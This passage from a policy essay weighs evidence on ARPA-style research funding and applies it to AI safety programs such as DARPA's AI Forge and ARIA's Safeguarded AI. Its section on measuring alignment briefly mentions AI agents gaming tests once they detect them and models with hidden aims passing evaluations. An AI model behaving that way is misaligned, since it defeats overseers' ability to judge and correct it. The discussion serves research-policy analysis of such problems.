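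Physics Today reported that ARPA-E objected to the study because it left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored. Goldstein argued, also in the agency's favor, that because critics assume an agency that takes big risks will waste more money, it is useful to know that ARPA-E's start-ups did no worse than safer ones.

The comparison with rejected applicants is biased in ARPA-E's favor, because the agency picked the companies it thought were best. The economist Sabrina Howell (2017) used a better method to study other Energy Department awards. Officials ranked the applicants and mostly funded them in order, so Howell could compare companies just above and just below the cutoff, which should be nearly alike. A first-stage award increased a company's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by at least 30%, according to the National Academies. It also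 raised the company's chance of raising venture capital by nine percentage points.

If ordinary awards help companies this much, an ARPA-E company's lead over an unfunded one may come entirely from the money and the endorsement, rather than from the program director. Howell's method is one of the best tools for evaluating directors' discretion, but it would be hard to use at ARPA-E because directors there use that discretion to fund proposals out of rank order, so there is no real cutoff.

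*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether grants change what scientists work on. It compares the publications of scientists funded by the Department of Energy and the NSF with those of similar scientists without those grants. After funding, scientists' work moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, which tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. This may be the most relevant ARPA-E result for AI safety, which is also short of researchers. But it doesn't show that program directors are necessary, because a peer-reviewed program with an equally specific topic might attract just as many people.

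### Two reviews by the National Academies

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have reviewed ARPA-E twice. The first review, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), covered the agency's first six years. The committee saw clear signs of progress toward ARPA-E's goals and thought it unreasonable to expect more given the agency's age and budget. It identified empowered program directors and active management as defining features, but claimed only that such features "have the potential to contribute" to the mission. MIT Technology Review noted that none of the companies the committee counted as successful had yet disrupted the energy industry.

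This review and Goldstein and Kearney's study of project selection should not count as two independent confirmations, because the study began as consulting work for the committee.

The committee for the second review, released in August 2026, found that companies with ARPA-E awards later got more patents and more follow-on funding than rejected applicants (Lowry 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). The committee's chair, Gary Marchant, said that the agency's unusual organization was central to its success. Comparing award winners with rejected applicants can't establish that, because the winners also received money.

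According to the committee's totals, reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, and those projects have produced at least 173 companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Some of the companies would have found investors anyway, and raising money is not the same as changing how people produce or use energy, so the private investment should not be counted as a return of more than three dollars on each public dollar.

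ARPA-E paid for the review, as Congress had directed. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One was a partner in a firm that invests in clean energy companies, including some that ARPA-E has funded, and the other oversaw laboratory staff who had ARPA-E funding. The Academies said they could not find anyone with equivalent expertise and no conflict.

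The committee criticized ARPA-E's hiring, which has shifted toward late-career program directors and those from national laboratories, and away from people who have worked only in industry. A large majority of directors have never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended a deliberate hiring strategy and performance measures that reward risk-taking. It also wanted Congress to triple the roughly $40 million a year that helps past award winners bring their technology to market, when they have few other sources of money.

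### Information or favoritism at DARPA

A program manager from industry may know which companies can do the work, but may also favor former colleagues. In the preliminary paper *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) tried to distinguish this knowledge from favoritism. They obtained DARPA's payment records for 2012 to 2019 through freedom of information requests and reconstructed managers' careers from LinkedIn and other public sources. They called a company or university "connected" if a DARPA manager who funded it had worked or studied there.

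Connected recipients made up about 37% of the sample and received 28% more money a year on average. They also produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more, even after Ebrahimi and colleagues adjusted for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding. Favoritism alone would not explain why they outperformed other recipients with similar records. The link was strongest for managers from industry and for privately held companies, whose abilities are hardest for an outsider to judge.

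Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether connected organizations were better in general by looking at projects that these organizations were already running when the connection first appeared. Those projects did not outperform, which suggests that managers knew something about how well a former employer suited a particular project.

The paper may not settle the matter. Its main model doesn't adjust for the size of the current grant, so larger grants may explain some of the extra patents. The researchers matched patents to projects by industry category and could not trace them to the funded work. They also had no data on rejected applicants, so they couldn't tell whether a manager had passed over a better team that he or she didn't know.

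The results are less reassuring for DARPA's 20 largest recipients, which get about half of its money. Connected organizations in this group received much more funding but were no better at producing patents than the average recipient outside it. Connected recipients in general also won 11% to 26% more related Pentagon contracts, but good contacts could explain that as easily as good technology. The paper is moderate evidence that managers use inside knowledge when they fund smaller organizations, but it does not rule out favoritism toward the largest ones.

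ARPA-E reassigns a proposal to another program director when the first has a conflict of interest. This protects against favoritism but loses some of the first director's knowledge. The loss would be greater in AI safety, where most qualified managers would already know many of the applicants.

### Rare successes and missing experiments

All of these studies count outcomes that appear within a few years, such as papers, patents and investment, but an ARPA agency exists to produce rare successes that may take decades to recognize. Suppose that one project in 1,000 transforms its field. The chance that a sample of 165 projects contains even one is about 15%. If good program directors doubled the success rate, the chance would rise to only 28%, so the sample would probably contain no transformative project either way. Goldstein and Kearney's data therefore can't show whether program directors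 are better or worse than peer reviewers at picking transformative projects.

More years of data would improve these studies, but would not show whether giving program managers more authority leads to better results. No study has varied that authority while keeping the money, topic and applicants the same. ARPA-E's program directors all have similar authority, and funders that give their staff less differ from ARPA-E in many other ways.

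Azoulay and colleagues suggested that existing agencies should vary the length of directors' terms, the frequency of reviews, and the size and duration of projects. An agency could also directly test how well directors select projects. It could set aside a few places in each program for high-scoring proposals that the director had rejected, fund them on the same terms as the director's own choices, and follow both groups for ten years or more.

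## AI safety programs already run on the ARPA pattern

Governments have begun to try the ARPA model on AI safety before there is better evidence that it works. In the United States, DARPA is setting up a program called AI Forge with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the government's standards agency. In Britain, ARIA has run its Safeguarded AI program since mid-2024. Neither program has produced enough to judge its results, but both had to decide how much power to give a program manager and how to plan research in a field that changes within months.

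### AI Forge

AI Forge began as one line in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. DARPA's guide for university teams, *AI Forge*, reprints the line, which calls for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to make it fail. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably do what people intend, so the term covers much of what other researchers call alignment.

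In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas. DARPA published the challenges on June 1 and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 responded, according to DARPA.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request sent to universities, describes projects of up to one year costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards a year. DARPA expects to open a new round about every six months. The first round had a lower cap of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the program's website. Computing costs are extra. In Azoulay and colleagues' example of an ARPA-E program, each team has $3 million for three years, so an AI Forge team can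 spend money faster but has a third of the time.

AI Forge departs from the ARPA model in how it chooses projects. A university submits a summary of up to five pages on one challenge. A governing council decides which teams may pitch their ideas and then picks the winners, who demonstrate their results to the council a year later. The program manager, Matthew Marge, does not have the power that DARPA managers usually have to choose projects.

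A council may protect against favoritism, but it may also filter out unusual ideas. It could back divisive proposals, as ARPA-E's directors did, if each member were free to champion a project, but not if it looked for agreement. Universities also filter ideas before AI Forge's council sees them, because each may submit only one summary per round, which its administration must endorse. A university with four good interpretability groups has to leave out three groups' ideas.

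The rules also limit who can do the research. Only US universities and military academies can lead projects, national laboratories cannot take part, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. In late November, the program's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, still gave October 23 as the release date for the next schedule. It also listed a new research agenda of nine challenges in four areas. The added area, AI assurance, covers how to justify trusting a system with a particular job, and one of the new challenges is to control AI that does research and development by itself. DARPA has revised its questions quickly, but even a project that started in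 December 2026 would run until late 2027.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's program started from a more specific technical idea. Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Experts, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on harm, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design a controller and prove that it stays within the limit if the model is accurate. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. The company would still have to trust the model and the limit.

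The first program director, David Dalrymple, had a budget of £59 million, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was scientific director. The plan had three parts: a mathematical language and software for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to automate that work, and applications. ARIA (2024) opened the first part with a £3.5 million call for proposals.

ARIA intended to give £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to one new organization in Britain for the machine learning work. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes an organization with strict security that would keep much of its research secret and have a board required to make decisions in the interest of humanity. Several groups would first get about four months of support to write detailed plans. ARIA (2025) set April 30, 2025 as the deadline for that stage and planned to take applications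 for the £18 million in June.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In November it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had progressed faster than it expected, and that improving the tools would now do more good than building specialized AI systems to use them. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she confirmed that ARIA had canceled the machine learning part and moved the £18 million to the tools.

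The program also gave up the political aim of Dalrymple's plan, which was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs of safety. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and that the program would instead help society withstand attacks and failures. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can hold up against skilled attackers. The HACMS proofs took a great deal of human work, and Ammann hopes AI can now do most of it. Later applications may include energy, transport and medical devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.

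ARIA's change of course could be an example of useful flexibility or of a poor first bet. In favor of flexibility, ARIA had not yet committed the £18 million, and Dalrymple, who had made the bet, was still in charge and willing to abandon it. A new organization with a long grant would have been much harder to redirect.

The bet looks weak even on the program's own assumptions. The program expected AI to become powerful enough to need a gatekeeper, so it had reason to expect that general-purpose models would soon be good at mathematics and programming. ARIA lost more time than money through the mistake, as it announced the change about 17 months into the 42-month program.

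Safeguarded AI's new plan is less vulnerable to fast progress in AI. A specialized AI system loses value as competing commercial models improve, but a tool for checking proofs becomes more useful as models become able to write more of them. AI companies might still build similar tools themselves. ARIA's flexibility seems to have turned a poor plan into a reasonable one, though the program is now narrower. It has more to do with securing software and infrastructure than with controlling how the most powerful AI systems are used.

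### Measuring progress

Interpretability, like brain research, may fail the first ARPA-able test, which requires a measurable mission, because nobody can set a deadline for "understanding" a model.

DARPA gets around this by asking, in one of its challenges, for methods that let operators predict and explain what a model will do. A program manager could turn that request into a milestone by asking a team to study a model's internal workings and forecast which of several hundred new situations will make it fail. The manager could then run the model in those situations and count the correct forecasts. This test would be specific enough to distinguish useful methods from useless ones, though it would not measure everything people mean by understanding.

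Alignment is harder to measure. A model that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may have recognized the tests. DARPA acknowledges that today's benchmark results do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and that capable agents can game a test once they detect it. Alignment has no equivalent of the HACMS red team. Hidden aims may go undetected until they cause harm, so a manager who rewarded good test scores might end up funding models that are better at passing tests.

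DARPA has responded by making measurement part of the research. In the first edition of its agenda, one challenge in each area was about evaluation, and the new area on assurance expands this work. This is a sensible use of public money, but it does not fully meet the test, because the program also needs a way to judge its new measures. Researchers could check whether evaluation results predict how a system behaves after release. That might take a few months for common failures, but there may be no cases to check against for rare disasters, which are the failures that matter most.

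Safeguarded AI avoids part of the problem, because a proof is either valid or not. The model and the limit on harm are still uncertain. A proof that a controller will keep a grid stable is worth little if the model leaves out something that causes blackouts. Ammann is therefore funding ways for people to inspect the assumptions behind a proof.

AI security research therefore passes the first test, while alignment research passes only where researchers can turn it into predictions or proofs. An agency that applied the test strictly would drift toward security, as ARIA's program has. This may be the best use of the ARPA model, but it would leave some of the most important questions in alignment to other kinds of funding.

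### What AI companies already do

DARPA addresses the test about market obstacles by arguing that military uses of AI raise problems with no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for problems such as keeping an AI agent from leaking information between classification levels. It is less so for problems such as limiting what agents can do and defending them against manipulation, because companies already have commercial reasons to work on those.

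The companies that helped choose the 15 challenges may have named problems they consider important but can't justify paying for, or they may have used the program to get the government to pay for research they would have done anyway. In its pitch, DARPA tells companies that the program lets them use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent", which suggests the second explanation. This is somewhat less worrying because DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, which would let small developers and foreign researchers use them too.

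Marge makes a better argument for public funding in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). Companies have the large models and computing power, while universities do the basic research and train new researchers, and neither can easily take on risky work that needs both. Through AI Forge, DARPA promises university teams access to frontier-scale models and computing, which an ordinary grant would rarely cover. The depth of that access matters for interpretability, because researchers who can only send questions to a model cannot study its internal workings. One of the 15 challenges is designed for researchers with this limited access, who must find the causes of failures from the outside.

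The result of this test can also change during a program. When ARIA planned its machine learning organization in 2024, it could reasonably expect that no company would build what it needed. By late 2025, general-purpose models were good enough that ARIA no longer wanted to fund a substitute. In energy or defense hardware, an agency can usually assume that a gap in the market will last as long as its projects do.

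Someone must also use the results, and GAO linked successful transition at DARPA to demand from the military or industry. AI Forge does fairly well on military demand, since GovSignals lists the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command among its sponsors. But a better way to train models will help these sponsors only if the companies that train the models adopt it. DARPA hopes to reduce the technical risk enough that the companies will invest in the research themselves.

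Safeguarded AI at first had a weaker plan for who would use its results. Its gatekeeper depended on governments demanding proofs of safety, and the program lost its most important customer when agreement became unlikely. Organizations that run critical software are a more realistic market. Ammann says it is still unclear how verified products will come into use and who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027. The maintenance question deserves an early answer because outsiders found the AI Cyber Challenge's code hard to run.

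### A young field on a moving target

AI safety easily passes the test of being a young field. DARPA describes the most promising work on the causes of model behavior as academic proofs of concept, and there is plenty of room to improve on it. But the S-shaped curve behind this test applies only if each year's work builds on the last. A safety method developed for one generation of models may not work on the next, which would put its developers back near the bottom of the curve.

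ARPA-E's timetable would make this worse, because it allows up to 18 months of design before three years of research. If ARIA had followed it from early 2024, its machine learning project would have begun in mid-2025. A few months later, with more than two and a half years of research left, ARIA would have concluded that the project was no longer worth doing.

AI Forge is much faster than a typical ARPA-E program. DARPA published an agenda 11 months after the Action Plan, and AI Forge projects last one year. The first results could arrive a little over two years after the Action Plan, compared with four and a half years for a typical ARPA-E program.

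Twelve months is enough for a university team to test an existing idea, but probably not to develop a new one. The team must hire people, get access to models and finish the research within the year, and the project's leader may spend as little as a fifth of his or her time on it. Even ARPA-E's early projects, which had about two years, overran on average.

One-year projects also replace some of the active management in the ARPA model. If a project is going badly, the funder can wait a few months and decline to pay for more. This is simpler than canceling it, but the funder loses the chance to rescue a good team by changing its task halfway through. Without midcourse changes or a manager who picks the teams, AI Forge starts to look like a well-designed series of fast grants.

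DARPA has also funded AICRAFT, a much shorter experiment run by the company AE Studio. The plan was to give six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each. Each researcher would receive a $1,000 stipend and spend about two hours a week explaining the idea and reviewing progress, while the engineers would put in more than 60 hours. The most promising pilots could continue for three months. AE Studio's hypothesis is that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that ordinary machine learning engineers, who are far more numerous, can do much of the testing.

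In a two-week pilot, researchers can learn that an idea fails, but not whether a method will still work on a more capable model. AICRAFT could still be useful as a cheap way to screen ideas before a longer program, since a few dozen such pilots might shorten a program director's search for a promising direction.

### The objection to military money

When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT to alignment researchers in early 2026, one of them objected that armed forces are the worst possible users of the results. The researcher argued that alignment can itself make a military AI system dangerous, because the system will do harm when ordered to. On this view, AI needs firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behavior, and researchers who help a military make AI obedient are working against safety.

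Defenders of the project answered that AICRAFT belongs to the Pentagon's budget category for basic science, not weapons development. They also argued that the military will build AI systems even if alignment researchers don't help, and that those systems will be worse. Finally, they said the military has an unusually strong reason to solve alignment, because it can't safely deploy a system that has hidden aims or behaves unpredictably in new conditions.

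The first answer is weak, since a budget category describes the kind of research and not how people will later use it. The second is stronger, but if alignment researchers make military AI more reliable, they probably also make the military more willing to use it, so fewer accidents may come with more deployment. The third is persuasive about accidents and hidden aims but does not address the objector's main concern, deliberate use.

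AI Forge offers some evidence that military funding leaves most of the technical problems unchanged, but that military funders decide in advance some questions about whether to use a technology at all. Much of AI Forge's agenda would also suit a civilian funder, including work on poisoned training data and on agents that their operators can't trust. But DARPA repeatedly asks for safeguards that do not reduce a system's effectiveness on its mission. In one challenge, on systems that keep learning after release, DARPA assumes that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A civilian safety program might have first asked whether that is true.

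The objection is more to the funder than to the ARPA model, so a government could address it by giving the work to a civilian agency, as Britain has done with ARIA. The work would then lose the Pentagon as a customer, and the experience of ARPA-H and Safeguarded AI shows that a replacement is hard to find.
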